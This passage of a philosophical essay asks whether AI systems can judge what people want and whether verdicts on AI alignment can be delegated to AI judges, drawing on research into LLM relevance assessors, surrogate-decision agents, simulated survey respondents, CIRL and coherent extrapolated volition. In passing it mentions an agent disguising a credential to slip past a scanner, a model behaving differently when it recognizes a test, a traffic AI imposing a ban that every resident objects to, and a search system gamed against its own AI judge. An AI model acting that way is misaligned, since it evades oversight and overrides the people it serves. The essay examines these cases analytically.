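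Preferences that people form only when asked both support and weaken their authority over what they want. No machine could have detected such a preference before the question, and the person's answer comes close to making it true. But whoever words the question strongly influences the answer. A person who prefers one gamble when choosing between two, and the other when pricing them, hasn't settled which she wants, and an AI that picks the question may settle it for her without either of them noticing.

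Adaptive preferences raise a different worry. These are wants that have shrunk to fit poor options, like those of the fox in the fable who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the fable to ask whether such wants should count in deciding what is good for a society. For example, a woman who grew up where girls don't go to school may say she has no wish to study, and she may be describing her wants accurately. The objection is that her want is a poor guide to what would be good for her, and first-person authority gives her no special standing on that question.

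She might also be wrong about what she wants. If a school opened and she enrolled the next morning, that would suggest she had been suppressing a wish to go. If she enrolled two years later, after watching her friends learn to read, the wish was probably new. An observer who saw only that she eventually went to school couldn't tell whether the wish was suppressed or new, and she might not be able to either.

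### A predictor that is never wrong

Suppose Ruth has until Sunday to choose between a job in Lisbon and her current job in Leeds. On Friday, a machine that always predicts people's choices correctly writes "Lisbon" on a card and seals it in an envelope.

The machine can take over all the work of finding out what Ruth wants and what she will do. A removal firm that needs to know whether to keep a van free should use the machine's forecast rather than ask Ruth, who would honestly say she has no idea. The machine may also identify which city attracts her more, which is a separate question because people don't always choose what attracts them most. But its forecast that Ruth will accept the Lisbon job isn't an acceptance, just as the surgeon's forecast wasn't the patient's consent.

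Now suppose that she gets to read the card on Saturday. Let f(x) be the city she will choose if the card reads x. A card that she has read is correct only if

f(x) = x

If Ruth is contrary and does the opposite of whatever she reads, then f(Lisbon) = Leeds and f(Leeds) = Lisbon, and no card can be correct. The machine may be able to predict what she will do, but it can't put a correct prediction on the card she reads. If she weighs the jobs for herself and chooses Lisbon whatever the card says, then f(Lisbon) = f(Leeds) = Lisbon, and the machine has predicted a choice that the card did not influence.

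In the most interesting case, Ruth is tired of deciding and resolves to go to whichever city is on the card. Then f(Lisbon) = Lisbon and f(Leeds) = Leeds, so either card would be correct. The machine can no longer find out which city she will choose, because what it writes determines her choice. It has to pick one, and its perfect record doesn't help it do so. So finding out what will be chosen can replace choosing only while someone else is still making the choice.

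Moran makes a related point about a person who treats her own states of mind purely as evidence. In the outline to his book, he writes that no improvement in theoretical access makes up for losing the authority to speak for her attitudes. However good the card is, Ruth still has to decide whether to go, and a forecast of her decision isn't a reason for it.

A defender of full delegation can accept all this and reply that choosing is not a judgment. The machine can judge which city Ruth will pick and, perhaps better than she can, which would make her happier and what she would give up for each. Beyond those judgments, choosing involves only a commitment, which is an act, like signing a contract. Moran would object that in making up her mind she judges and commits herself in one step. Often she does, but a person can also judge without committing, as when someone concludes that Lisbon is better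 and stays in Leeds. So the reply seems largely right. Only Ruth can commit herself or appoint someone to do it for her, and that belongs to the authorizing role.

People seem to care about keeping this authority. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, surveyed 289 American adults about 45 tasks that AI agents might do for them, from booking travel to supporting someone in distress. In their written answers, respondents were often happy for the AI to do much of the work while they stayed involved, supervised it or had the final say. These answers are evidence of what people want to keep now, but not of whether they would want the same with an agent that had never failed them.

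### When the AI has shaped the want

So far the machine has only observed, but an assistant that someone talks to every day also influences her. Suppose it has spent a year praising life by the sea, and she now wants to move to the coast. If someone asks the assistant what she wants and it says she wants to move to the coast, the answer is true and she will confirm it.

She may also say that she has always wanted this. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment by Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell in which students wrote essays against their own opinions, believing they had freely chosen to. Their opinions shifted toward the views in the essays. The experimenters then asked what they had thought a week earlier, and the students reported their new opinions as their old ones. A control group remembered accurately. People can evidently acquire a new attitude without noticing that they have changed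 their minds.

Davidson limits first-person authority to the present tense. A person who uses an AI assistant has special authority on whether she wants to live by the sea now, but not on whether she wanted to last year or what changed her mind. Asking her is therefore a poor way to find out whether the assistant has shaped what she wants.

Scoring the assistant for accuracy doesn't help either, because it can make its report match what she wants by changing the report or by changing what she wants. Developers who reward only the match reward both. To tell them apart, someone needs a record of what she wanted before using the assistant, or a comparison with similar people who didn't use it, which is how Bem and McConnell detected the change in their students.

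Parents, friends and advertisers shape people's wants too, and nobody concludes that the wants aren't real. Here, unusually, the same system shapes the want and then certifies it. A second, independent AI could do the checking, so this is no reason to reserve the judgment for humans. The assistant's influence even counts against leaving the judgment to the woman herself, who is badly placed to see it. Telling her about it might help, though. Nisbett and Wilson cite Harold Kelley's observation that experiments like the essay study would fail if participants realized how much the experimenter was pressuring them, because they would no longer take their behavior as a sign of their own attitudes. Once the woman learns what her assistant has been doing, she may or may not still want the coast.

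### How much authority survives

A person's authority about what she wants would be incorrigible if nothing could ever show her to be wrong. Kate's mistake about her mother rules that out. The authority would be merely presumptive if a person's word stood only until better evidence came along, and if she could lose even that presumption, as an eyewitness does when she turns out to be shortsighted. Davidson defends a position in between, which one might call defeasible authority. Evidence can overturn any particular report, but a person never loses her special claim to be right about her own attitudes, and her next report carries the same weight.

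The evidence best supports treating a person's account of what she wants now as correct unless there is good reason to doubt it. The experiments support at most a weak presumption that she is right about why she wants it and how long she has wanted it. She has the final say on what she resolves to do, because that decision is hers to make.

A person's sincere judgment about what she wants therefore doesn't settle what her inclinations are, and it settles her resolutions only because she is deciding something. An AI judge could rely heavily on what people say about themselves and still have the final say, including in the rare case where it concludes that someone is wrong about herself. It is hard to imagine a judge that ignored such reports, since machines learn about minds from them. The Stanford entry makes this point about pain, which a brain scan can identify only because researchers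 have already matched scans with what people say they feel. Moran adds that one can treat a person's words as mere symptoms on a particular occasion, but not in general. If the purpose is only to find out what a person wants, nothing would be lost by giving a good enough judge the final say.

Even if people could never be wrong about their own wants, that wouldn't make anyone an authority on what humans in general want. None of the 289 people in the survey by Wheeler and colleagues could have learned by introspection how willing Americans are to delegate their travel bookings. That is a statistical question, and a respondent's opinion about it has no more authority than that of someone who wasn't surveyed.

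Sometimes knowing exactly what each person wants doesn't settle what the group wants. Suppose three friends are planning a holiday. Ann ranks the mountains first, then the lake, then the city. Ben ranks the lake first, then the city, then the mountains. Carla ranks the city first, then the mountains, then the lake. By two votes to one, they prefer the mountains to the lake, the lake to the city, and the city to the mountains, so the group has no first choice even though each friend knows what they want. Somebody has to pick a rule for combining the three rankings, and Ann's knowledge of what she wants doesn't give her any special right to pick it.

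## How well machines judge on people's behalf

People often need to know what someone wants but can't or don't ask her. A search engine has to predict which pages a stranger will find useful, a doctor may have to decide for an unconscious patient, and a polling firm may want to avoid phoning everyone. AI models now do some of this judging. Their record is a test of the constitutive claim, which holds that a person's own verdict is what makes an answer right. If that claim is true, even the most accurate machine should leave something out.

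### Grading search engines

Researchers mostly evaluate search engines by the Cranfield method, which goes back to Cyril Cleverdon's indexing experiments in the 1960s. It requires a test collection, which Soboroff (2024), in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*, writes as

C = {D, S, R}

D is a set of documents, S is a set of search needs, and R lists which documents are relevant to each need. A search engine scores well if it ranks the relevant documents near the top of its results. No user has to be present, so researchers can reuse the collection for years.

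Someone has to produce R, though. At the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), run by the US standards agency NIST, teams submit ranked lists of documents and the organizers pool the top ones. Traditionally, the person who invented the search topic then reads the pool and marks what is relevant. *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (Faggioli, Dietz and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a TREC task whose 50 topics produced more than 86,000 documents to judge. Judging them took over 700 hours and cost about $15,000. In the paper's own pilot, GPT-3.5 judged nearly 11,000 passages for $112.

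Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues (2024), in *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, tried the replacement during a real TREC evaluation, with 77 submissions from 19 teams. Their tool, UMBRELA, asks GPT-4o to grade each passage from 0 to 3. NIST's assessors independently graded the passages for 27 topics. The researchers then ranked the submissions by each set of grades and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau:

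τ = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / all pairs

Two rankings agree on a pair of submissions if both put the same one ahead. On a standard measure of the top twenty results, τ was 0.89, so the human and machine grades ranked roughly one pair in eighteen differently. The researchers concluded that UMBRELA could replace the assessors for this purpose, and that having people work alongside it brought no obvious benefit. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) also cites values of 0.8 and higher, and *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) reports similar rankings on most measures, but not all.

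The grades match less well than the rankings. Within single topics, τ averaged only 0.55. UMBRELA also tended to grade higher than the assessors, giving its top grade to 384 passages that they put one grade lower and to 263 that they also put at the top. Much of this disagreement cancels out when averaged over topics, so the grades are good enough for ranking engines but less reliable for deciding whether a particular page answers someone's question.

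### Privileged because human

In *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment* (2024), Clarke and Dietz wrote that human judgments are "privileged precisely because they are created by humans". A year earlier, Faggioli and colleagues, including Clarke and Dietz, had said their main concern was that language models are not people.

This sounds like a constitutive claim. Hart's comparison of the two scorers suggests testing it by asking whether the machine can be right when it disagrees with the human assessor. It seems that it can. One query asked why cancer rates are higher on the east coast. A NIST assessor gave the top grade to a passage about people of Ashkenazi Jewish, or Eastern European, heritage, while UMBRELA marked it as not relevant. Upadhyay and colleagues took the query to mean the east coast of the United States and agreed with UMBRELA. The assessor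 may have read the query differently, but her grade didn't make the passage useful to someone asking about the US east coast.

So an assessor's grade is presumably evidence of what the searcher would find useful. Faggioli and colleagues argue that only the user can tell which results are useful. But the assessors in the 2024 study weren't the users. The topics came from Bing's search logs, so NIST's assessors were interpreting strangers' queries, just as GPT-4o was.

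In *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences*, Thomas, Spielman and colleagues (2023) at Microsoft compared how well people and GPT-4 predict which search results a searcher will prefer. They used about 2.5 million pairs of results that real searchers had labeled, usually at or near the time of the search. Compared with Microsoft's typical crowd workers, its best crowd workers were 19% more accurate at matching those labels, its own employees were 24% more accurate, and GPT-4 was 28% more accurate at a twentieth of the cost. Microsoft had chosen GPT-4's instructions because they led to good agreement with searchers, which helped the model, but it also trains its human labelers to agree with searchers. If the searcher's own judgment is the standard, GPT-4 judged on her behalf better than the human labelers did in this case.

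Human assessors don't agree with one another very well either. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Thomas and colleagues used earlier data to calculate a kappa of 0.52 between two groups of trained assessors. Other researchers had found 0.24 to 0.52 for crowd workers and 0.58 for workers in a supervised lab on the same TREC collection that Thomas and colleagues used for GPT-4. GPT-4 reached 0.64 with the best of 32 sets of instructions, but rewording those instructions moved the figure between 0.50 and 0.72, for no reason the researchers could see. Thomas and colleagues also cite a study in which assessors who saw a document a second time repeated their first label only 52% of the time.

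Voorhees noted in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* that individual assessments vary widely, but she found that different assessors' labels rank search engines almost identically, with τ around 0.94. *Variations in Relevance Judgments* (2025) found the same combination of low agreement and stable rankings in a newer collection. The difference between her 0.94 and UMBRELA's 0.89 may not be machine error, because the figures come from different collections. Upadhyay and colleagues lacked the time and money to have a second person grade their topics, so nobody knows how closely two humans would have agreed on them.

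AI judges make some clear errors. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open models on a four-point scale. The models graded passages higher than humans had in 45% to 67% of cases and lower in only 5% to 12%, and they were about as confident when wrong as when right. Padding a weak passage without changing its meaning tended to raise its grade. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (Balog, Metzler and Qin, 2025) found that AI judges favor search systems built on language models and have trouble telling apart systems of similar quality. These are good reasons not to trust these judges, but errors of this kind tend to diminish, and the models that Yu and colleagues tested were tiny by current standards.

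### The team that used the judge as its search engine

The circularity argument looks more like an objection in principle. Soboroff points out that retrieving documents and evaluating retrieval are the same problem, since both require predicting whether a document is relevant. Anyone with a good AI judge could therefore use it as a search engine, which would get a perfect score when evaluated by that same judge.

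Clarke and Dietz describe an entry to the 2024 evaluation that was built to exploit this. The team pooled the top 20 documents from 15 preliminary searches, then had GPT-4o grade them and compare the best ones in pairs. The entry ranked fifth by UMBRELA's grades and 28th by the human grades.

They then simulated every team doing something similar, re-sorting each submission using UMBRELA's grades. The submissions improved according to the human grades, but the human and UMBRELA grades agreed much less about which submissions were best. Among the top 60, τ fell from about 0.84 to 0.63, and among the top five it was −0.40, meaning that seven of the ten pairs were in opposite order. Twelve submissions scored above 0.95 out of 1 by UMBRELA's grades but only 0.68 to 0.72 by the human grades. With only 27 topics, some of the reshuffling at the top may be noise, but the inflated scores are hard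 to explain that way.

The objection would not apply to a perfectly accurate judge. If the judge's grades always matched what searchers found useful, an engine that copied them would deserve its perfect score. Circularity does damage because the engine inherits the judge's mistakes and the score then hides them. The simulation does show how demanding the standard of accuracy has to be. UMBRELA's grades agreed well with people's on submissions that mostly hadn't been designed to score well with it, and agreed much less once they had. A judge fit to take over the category would have to stay accurate while developers optimized against it.

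Soboroff has a further argument, that an answer key is a ceiling. If an engine finds a relevant document that the key has marked as irrelevant, the engine loses points for it, so no engine can score better than the key. He concludes that using a language model as the key stops researchers from measuring anything better than that model. But the proof doesn't depend on who wrote the key, and he says that it applies to human keys too. This is awkward for the reservation view, if anything, since some of the machines' measured inferiority could be human error. (Soboroff is also one of the authors of the UMBRELA study, which cites him as holding the contrary position.)

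Perfect accuracy would not settle which standard to apply. "Relevant" might mean on the topic, trustworthy, or worth including in a report, and UMBRELA could apply any of these once someone had picked one. In *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?*, Dietz now favors having human experts decide which pieces of information matter for a request and having the model search the text for them. The essay cites work by Shankar and colleagues on "criteria drift", in which people revise their criteria as they grade, partly because of the examples they happen to see. They are still deciding on the standard while they grade, so if a machine graded for them from the start, the standard would have to be settled some other way.

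Dietz's main reason for the division, however, is the practical one that people tend to approve a machine's score if they see it before forming their own view. The UMBRELA study may show this effect. Within topics, τ averaged 0.55 when assessors worked without seeing the machine's grades and 0.72 when they corrected grades they could see. But the two groups worked on different topics, and some assessors may have been persuaded that the machine's grades were right. Either way, agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy when the human has already seen the machine's answer.

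### Patients who cannot answer

If a patient with advanced dementia cannot say whether she wants doctors to try to restart her heart, they often ask her relatives what she would have chosen. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2006), in *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers*, pooled 16 studies and found that relatives and other surrogates predicted patients' choices correctly 68% of the time. Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025), in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, likewise say that surrogates misrepresent patients' wishes in about a third of cases.

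Researchers get these figures by asking patients who can still speak for themselves what they would want and comparing their answers with their surrogates' guesses. Once a patient has lost the capacity to decide, there is no answer to compare with. Her husband can still choose wrongly for her, which would be impossible if only her actual verdict could make a choice right for her. He can be wrong because he is trying to work out what she would say, and a machine can try to work that out too.

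In 2014, Rid and Wendler proposed a "patient preference predictor", which would estimate a patient's wishes from those of people with similar characteristics. In 2024, Earp and colleagues suggested instead training a language model on the patient's own writings and past decisions. Critics worry that the earlier kind of predictor might get the answer right for reasons that aren't the patient's. It might predict from her age and religion that she'd refuse resuscitation, when her own reason is that she doesn't want to burden her daughter. The personalized version partly meets this objection, which greater accuracy alone would not do.

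Sim and colleagues built a simple personalized agent using GPT-4o and tested it with 15 people in Singapore, all over 40. Each person told the agent which daily activities and goals of care mattered to them, and rated how much pain and expense they would accept for a longer life. They then read five scenarios, ranging from a treatable infection to the last weeks of a terminal illness with the family in dispute. For each scenario, they first decided whether they would want resuscitation, then saw the agent's recommendation and its reasons. Their feedback went into the agent's instructions for the next scenario.

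The study reports that people agreed with the agent in 65 of 75 cases, or 86.7%. This figure isn't comparable with the 68% for surrogates, because it includes nine cases in which the agent recommended the opposite of what the person had already chosen, and the person, after reading its reasoning, said that it had got their decision right. The agent's recommendation matched the person's earlier choice in only 56 cases, or 75%, which is the fairer figure to compare with 68%. Even that comparison doesn't show that the agent would do better than a husband or a daughter, because the study had so few people, the scenarios were different, and no relatives took the same test.

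The nine changes of mind are more interesting than the average. The agent may have reminded people of something they cared about and had overlooked, or its fluent explanation may have talked them out of a sound decision about their own deaths. The researchers thought the agent and the participants influenced each other. Nine of the 15 participants also revised their stated preferences at least once during the session, so the agent was trying to match preferences that were changing, perhaps partly because of it. A better model would miss fewer of the considerations that participants complained about, such as money and their families' feelings. It might also be more persuasive, which would raise its agreement rate whether or not it understood people any better. Comparing its recommendations with choices that people made beforehand, as the table of results allows, removes that problem.

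If the agent were always right about what the patient would say, her husband could no longer claim to decide because he knows her best, but he might still have a claim because she chose him. In Singapore a person can appoint a proxy whose powers begin when she loses capacity, although doctors there don't have to follow the proxy's instructions about resuscitation and must consider the patient's best interests. Six of the 15 participants had nobody they could name for such a role. Someone in that position might reasonably appoint the agent, which would then have whatever authority she was able to give it. If a hospital installed the same agent without asking her, its predictions would be just as good, but it would decide on the hospital's authority, not hers.

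The same goes for the worry about reasons. A patient who would hate an algorithm inferring her wishes from her religion can rule that out in advance, and one who cares only about getting the right treatment can accept it. Some participants wanted the agent to act as a proxy, with a human approving its decisions. That may be wise when the system is wrong a quarter of the time, but human approval would add no information if the system were never wrong. A family might still want a person who is accountable to them.

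### Simulated survey respondents

Market researchers and social scientists have begun to survey language models that stand in for particular people. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model, which then answered survey questions as each person would. On the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes, the model matched participants' answers 85% as accurately as participants matched their own answers two weeks later.

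The 85% is a ratio and easy to misread. The simulations matched about 69% of the answers, and people matched about 81% of their own. One might think that a machine could at best match a person as often as she matches herself, but it could do better. Suppose that she gives her usual answer to a yes-or-no question with probability p, independently each time. Two of her own answers agree with probability

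p² + (1 − p)²

while a machine that always names her usual answer agrees with her with probability p. If p is 0.9, she agrees with herself 82% of the time and the machine agrees with her 90% of the time. So a simulation that is 85% as consistent with a person as she is with herself still has a good deal of room for improvement. And a machine that had used up that room would be a better guide to her usual view than any one of her own answers, which is hard to square with the idea that each answer makes itself true.

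Later tests have been less favorable. *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (Peng et al., 2025) used extensive survey data to build simulations of individual Americans, or "digital twins", and compared them with the same people in 19 new studies covering 164 outcomes. The correlation between a twin's answers and the person's was only about 0.2 on average. The twins also varied less than the people did, and detailed personal data did little to improve predictions of a person's exact answers. The two results are compatible because the new studies included experiments and unfamiliar questions, while much of the General Social Survey asks about settled attitudes that might well come up in a two-hour interview. Together, they suggest that the simulations are weakest where people haven't already said something close to the answer.

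All of these are errors of prediction. Without them, a firm that wanted to know how many people would buy a new kind of yogurt could learn as much from the twins as from real customers. But a town council that had promised to consult its residents before closing the swimming pool would still have to ask the residents themselves, just as an election would still be necessary even if its result could be forecast perfectly.

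## Whether a verdict on alignment is a judgment of what humans want

Even if only people can settle what they want, it doesn't follow that only people can settle whether an AI is aligned with them, because setting a standard is different from checking whether something meets it. For example, only the customer can decide how long she wants her curtains to be, but anyone with a tape measure can check whether they are that long, and she may measure them wrong herself.

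### The parts of an alignment verdict

One can write the verdict that a system is aligned as

d(B, T) ≤ ε

T is the target, meaning the wants, interests or instructions that the system ought to serve. B is the system's behavior, including what it would do in situations that haven't come up yet. The function d gives how far the behavior falls short of the target, and ε is the largest acceptable shortfall. (Nobody can put numbers on most of this. The formula just keeps four questions apart.)

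B is a fact about the system. If an agent disguises a credential to get it past a scanner, it has done so whether or not anyone approves. People can't learn by introspection what a model would do next month, as they may be able to learn their own intentions, so a human verdict on B can only be evidence about B. The same is true of d if the target is precise enough, such as when the question is whether an agent altered a database it was told not to alter.

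The tolerance ε is different because setting it is an act of accepting risk, which takes someone with standing. Suppose a system for dispensing medicine gives the wrong dose once in a million prescriptions. A machine can estimate that rate, compare it with pharmacists' error rate, and predict whether patients would put up with it, but doing so does not amount to accepting the risk.

Setting the target can also be such an act, and when people form a want by stating it, their statement may even make it true that they want it. Human verdicts could therefore be irreplaceable for T and ε. But an AI judge could take both from people and work out the rest, and it could be right even when the people who set the target disagreed with it.

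### Six things an AI could be aligned with

How much people have to contribute to T depends on the kind of target. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, sets out six. Suppose that Nadia tells an AI assistant to put her savings wherever they will earn the most:

- **Instructions:** the assistant does what she literally said, even if the highest return comes from a fund that may collapse. King Midas got this kind of alignment when everything he touched turned to gold.
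- **Expressed intentions:** it does what she meant, which was presumably somewhere safe.
- **Revealed preferences:** it goes by her behavior. She buys lottery tickets every week, so it may conclude that she likes long odds.
- **Informed preferences:** it does what she would want if she were rational and knew the facts.
- **Interests:** it does what is objectively best for her, which she might not choose even if she knew everything.
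- **Values:** it does what it morally ought to do, as she or her society defines this. That might rule out a profitable arms company.

Nadia can be wrong about whether her assistant is aligned with any of these, if only because she may not know where it put the money. Her authority also differs from one target to the next. She decides what instruction to give, and she has first-person authority on what she meant. Her revealed preferences depend on what she does, and her bank may have a better record of that than she has. She has to guess at her informed preferences, just as anyone else does, because they are what she would choose if she knew more. She is well placed to judge her own interests but can still be mistaken about them.

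Developers still rely heavily on revealed preferences, for instance by giving users what their clicks suggest they want. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an emerging consensus that this isn't enough, because such preferences may be misinformed, harmful or adapted to poor circumstances. Moving to a better target would give Nadia's own verdict less authority.

Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, notes that in practice an AI would have to align with people's beliefs about value. He argues that the task is to find fair ways to choose principles for AI, rather than to find the true moral theory and build it in. Someone who had found the true theory probably couldn't convince everyone else by evidence and reason alone, so building it into a powerful technology would impose it on people who reasonably disagree. People might instead start from principles that already have support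 across cultures, such as human rights. They might ask what everyone would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own beliefs or position in society. Or they might debate and vote.

This is a better reason to reserve the choice of target than anything in the psychology of wanting, because it still applies if the machine has the right answer. What it reserves, though, is the choice of principles, and an AI could still judge whether a system follows them. It doesn't even reserve the choice under every procedure. A good enough AI could work out what people would choose behind the veil of ignorance without anyone actually choosing, whereas a vote needs voters. (Gabriel suggests, tentatively, that people behind the veil might want opportunities for human control because they value their own freedom. If so, a machine that ran the procedure correctly would learn that it should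 leave some decisions to people.)

### A preference the machine has to infer

Some researchers have modeled the evidential role mathematically. In an assistance game, a machine tries to satisfy a person's preferences without knowing at first what they are. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines a version with two players, a human and a robot. The human knows a number θ that describes her preferences, the robot doesn't, and both receive a reward equal to the outcome's value to her.

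In one of their examples, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1. The human first makes two items in any mix. The robot watches and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.52, so she slightly prefers paperclips. Working alone, she would make two. If the robot responds to that by making 90 more, she ends up with 92, worth 92 × 0.52 = 47.84. If she makes one of each and the robot then makes 50 of each, she ends up with 51 of each, worth 51. So she should make one of each, provided the robot will respond that way. Someone who treated her action as the standard would wrongly conclude that she had no preference.

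Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the robot can play optimally by tracking only the state of the world and its belief about θ. The robot learns about the human's preferences from her actions only by updating that belief.

The same reasoning determines when a machine like this should let a person overrule it. Suppose it is about to accept an invitation for her. The evening is worth 60 to her if she likes the hosts and −40 if she doesn't, and as far as the machine knows, the two are equally likely. On average, accepting without asking is worth

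0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × (−40) = 10

while asking first is worth

0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 0 = 30

because she will decline if she dislikes them. Once the machine is certain that she likes the hosts, asking and accepting are both worth 60. If she sometimes gives the wrong answer by mistake, asking is worth less. So the machine has a reason to defer only while her answer might tell it something, which is bad news for anyone who hoped that uncertainty about human wants would keep machines deferential for good.

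The model assumes that human verdicts are only evidence, so it does not prove it. In the game, θ is fixed from the start and the human knows it perfectly. Real people often form a preference while answering a question, but the game has no move for forming one, and it does not represent permission either.

### What people would want if they knew more

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed a target much further from what people currently say. In its opening example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky distinguishes Fred's decision, which is for box A, from his "volition", which is for box B. Coherent extrapolated volition extends this idea to all of humanity. It is roughly what we would want "if we knew more, thought faster", were more like the people we wish we were, and had grown up further together, to the extent that our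 wishes would then agree.

Everyone alive could be wrong about whether an AI meets this target. Yudkowsky calls the gap between a person and her extrapolated volition "distance". The distance is short if she would readily agree with the result once someone explained it, medium if she would first need a long education, and long if she would find it incomprehensible. He thinks even a good future is bound to contain something that would horrify people today, as the America of 2000 would have horrified many Americans in 1800, including most abolitionists.

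If he is right, people's rejection of a system is weak evidence against it. By Bayes' rule, learning that people reject a system multiplies the odds that it is aligned by

P(rejected | aligned) / P(rejected | misaligned)

If people would reject both kinds almost every time, this ratio is close to 1 and a judge learns almost nothing from their rejection. The judge might learn more from their reasons. For example, alarm at a plan that would kill everyone is a fairly good sign that something has gone wrong, while disgust at unfamiliar marriages is a poor one.

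Yudkowsky doesn't want people to override one another on this basis. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, he writes, that settles the matter between humans, because people extrapolate unreliably and are too ready to meddle in others' lives for their own good. But these objections concern the judge's accuracy and motives, so they could fail to apply to a better judge. Yudkowsky also says that different precautions apply to a powerful AI.

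He also considered whether a "Last Judge" should look at the predicted outcome and approve or stop it. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, imagines ancient Greeks who build such a system, peek at the result, and are appalled by the lack of glorious deaths in battle. If they override it, they defeat its purpose. If they refuse to look, a fault in the system might turn their world into paperclips. One suggestion is to let a single person look and answer only "proceed" or "stop". Her answer would be useful for catching faults, but it wouldn't make the system aligned or misaligned. (Arbital also warns that the whole target is far too difficult for anyone's first attempt at an advanced AI.)

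Even this target leaves something for people to settle. Yudkowsky intends the system to replace itself or shut down if people's extrapolated wishes turn out to be against having an AI act on them. Where the future depends on decisions that humanity hasn't made yet, he intends it to keep the options open and wait. In those cases there is no existing answer to find, so people would create the answer by deciding. Nobody knows how common such cases are, but there could be a great many if people who heard the same arguments in a different order would end up wanting different things.

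### When the written standard runs out

In practice, developers write down principles and ask people or models to apply them. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, measured how often such principles decide a case. They used two datasets in which human annotators had chosen between pairs of chatbot answers. For each pair, GPT-4o reported which answer, if either, better followed each of 21 principles, such as being helpful and respecting human rights.

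The principles conflicted in 15% to 20% of pairs. If a user feels unwell, "take an aspirin" may be the more helpful answer, while "see a doctor" better follows the principle of referring people to experts. In other pairs, no principle favored either answer. Whoever judges these cases has to use discretion, and so decides part of what the system will be aligned with.

The annotators also chose against the principles in 28.9% of the cases where the principles agreed in one dataset, and 14.4% in the other. Buyl and colleagues call this arbitrary, which seems harsh. The researchers chose the 21 principles from a separate project, so the annotators hadn't been asked to follow them. The consensus also rests on GPT-4o's reading of the principles, which itself takes discretion, for example in deciding whether an answer is cruel. Some of the apparent arbitrariness may be GPT-4o's error or the annotators'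 good sense.

Razeghi (2026) argues in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* that a longer list of principles wouldn't remove the need for interpretation, and that some of this interpretation shows up only when a model writes its own answers. Its response may be a clarifying question, a refusal, or a cautious attempt, and a test that offers only two ready-made answers won't show which of these it would give.

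Applying a standard partly settles what the standard is, which blurs the line between T and d. This also matters for alignment work, which is commonly divided into specifying what counts as misalignment and testing whether a system shows it. Machines already do much of the testing, but specifying looks harder to hand over because there is no independent set of correct answers to check it against.

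According to one recent argument, people could delegate the specifying as well. Scientists rely on results they have never checked, and officials need some latitude to fit general rules to odd cases. On this view, people can let an AI judge refine the principles without full insight into it, as long as it can handle cases the rules leave open, does so predictably, and remains correctable, so that people can find and fix its mistakes. Even on this view, a model that behaves differently when it recognizes a test fails the last condition, because it hides its mistakes.

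A predictable judge can still have the wrong priorities. Buyl and colleagues worked out how each annotator, human or machine, ranked the principles when they conflicted. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced similar rankings, but each put about 35% of pairs of principles in the opposite order from the human annotators on one dataset, and around 25% or somewhat less on the other. Being able to correct the judge protects people more, but it assumes that someone other than the judge can decide what counts as a mistake. If people keep that power, they can delegate the work of specifying what they want and still have the final say.

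But the need for discretion doesn't show that a human must exercise it. Reward models, which score answers during training, came closer to the annotators once researchers had trained them on the annotators' choices, with 14% to 21% of pairs in the opposite order. The annotators also don't seem to have had any special standing. Buyl and colleagues quote Anthropic as saying that it largely let crowd workers follow their own intuitions about what was helpful or harmful, and report that OpenAI selected labelers partly for agreeing with its researchers. Patients gave no authority to a crowd worker who prefers "see a doctor", so they would lose nothing if a model with the same priorities replaced her.

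### A ban that everyone would come to like

Suppose an AI system managing a town's streets closes all of them to private cars, and every resident objects. Suppose also that they would all endorse the ban after learning the facts and thinking through the arguments, whatever order these came in.

Nobody disputes what the system did. If the target is the residents' informed preferences, the system is aligned and the residents who call it misaligned are wrong. If the target is their instructions, and they told it to keep the streets open, it is misaligned. An AI judge that knew which target applied could reach the correct verdict in either case.

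A defender of full delegation can say that the protests are evidence of what the residents want now, and that a good enough judge will give them whatever weight they deserve. She might add that the judge could also choose the target, since the residents would approve of its choice on reflection. A defender of the reservation view can reasonably reply that approval the residents would give later isn't permission now, just as a patient's later gratitude isn't consent.

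That reply is right about the ban, but it doesn't follow that the residents must be the ones to judge whether the system is aligned. The system can match their informed preferences perfectly and still lack permission to act on them. If they want protection from this, they can add to the alignment target a rule that the system must never do what they currently reject. The ban would then make the system misaligned, and an AI judge could establish that as well as any resident.

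Real residents would also have no guarantee that they would come to endorse the ban, since a faulty system might assure them of it as confidently as a sound one. They would be sensible to switch the system off, at least until they had a judge that could tell the two apart. Even if they had such a judge, the system should have asked them first. It could have shown them the evidence, closed one street for a month, and asked again, much as someone might help Fred by opening both boxes and letting him look. If they would endorse the ban on reflection, asking would have meant some extra months or years of traffic.

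## Whether shared failure modes make alignment verdicts uniquely undelegable

A town that doubts its traffic AI could ask a second AI to check it. But if the second has the same faults as the first, it will approve the very decisions that most need stopping. This worry leads to an argument for keeping alignment verdicts with people, and it works even if people have no special authority over what they want:

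1. A judge is useful only if it doesn't share the errors of what it judges.
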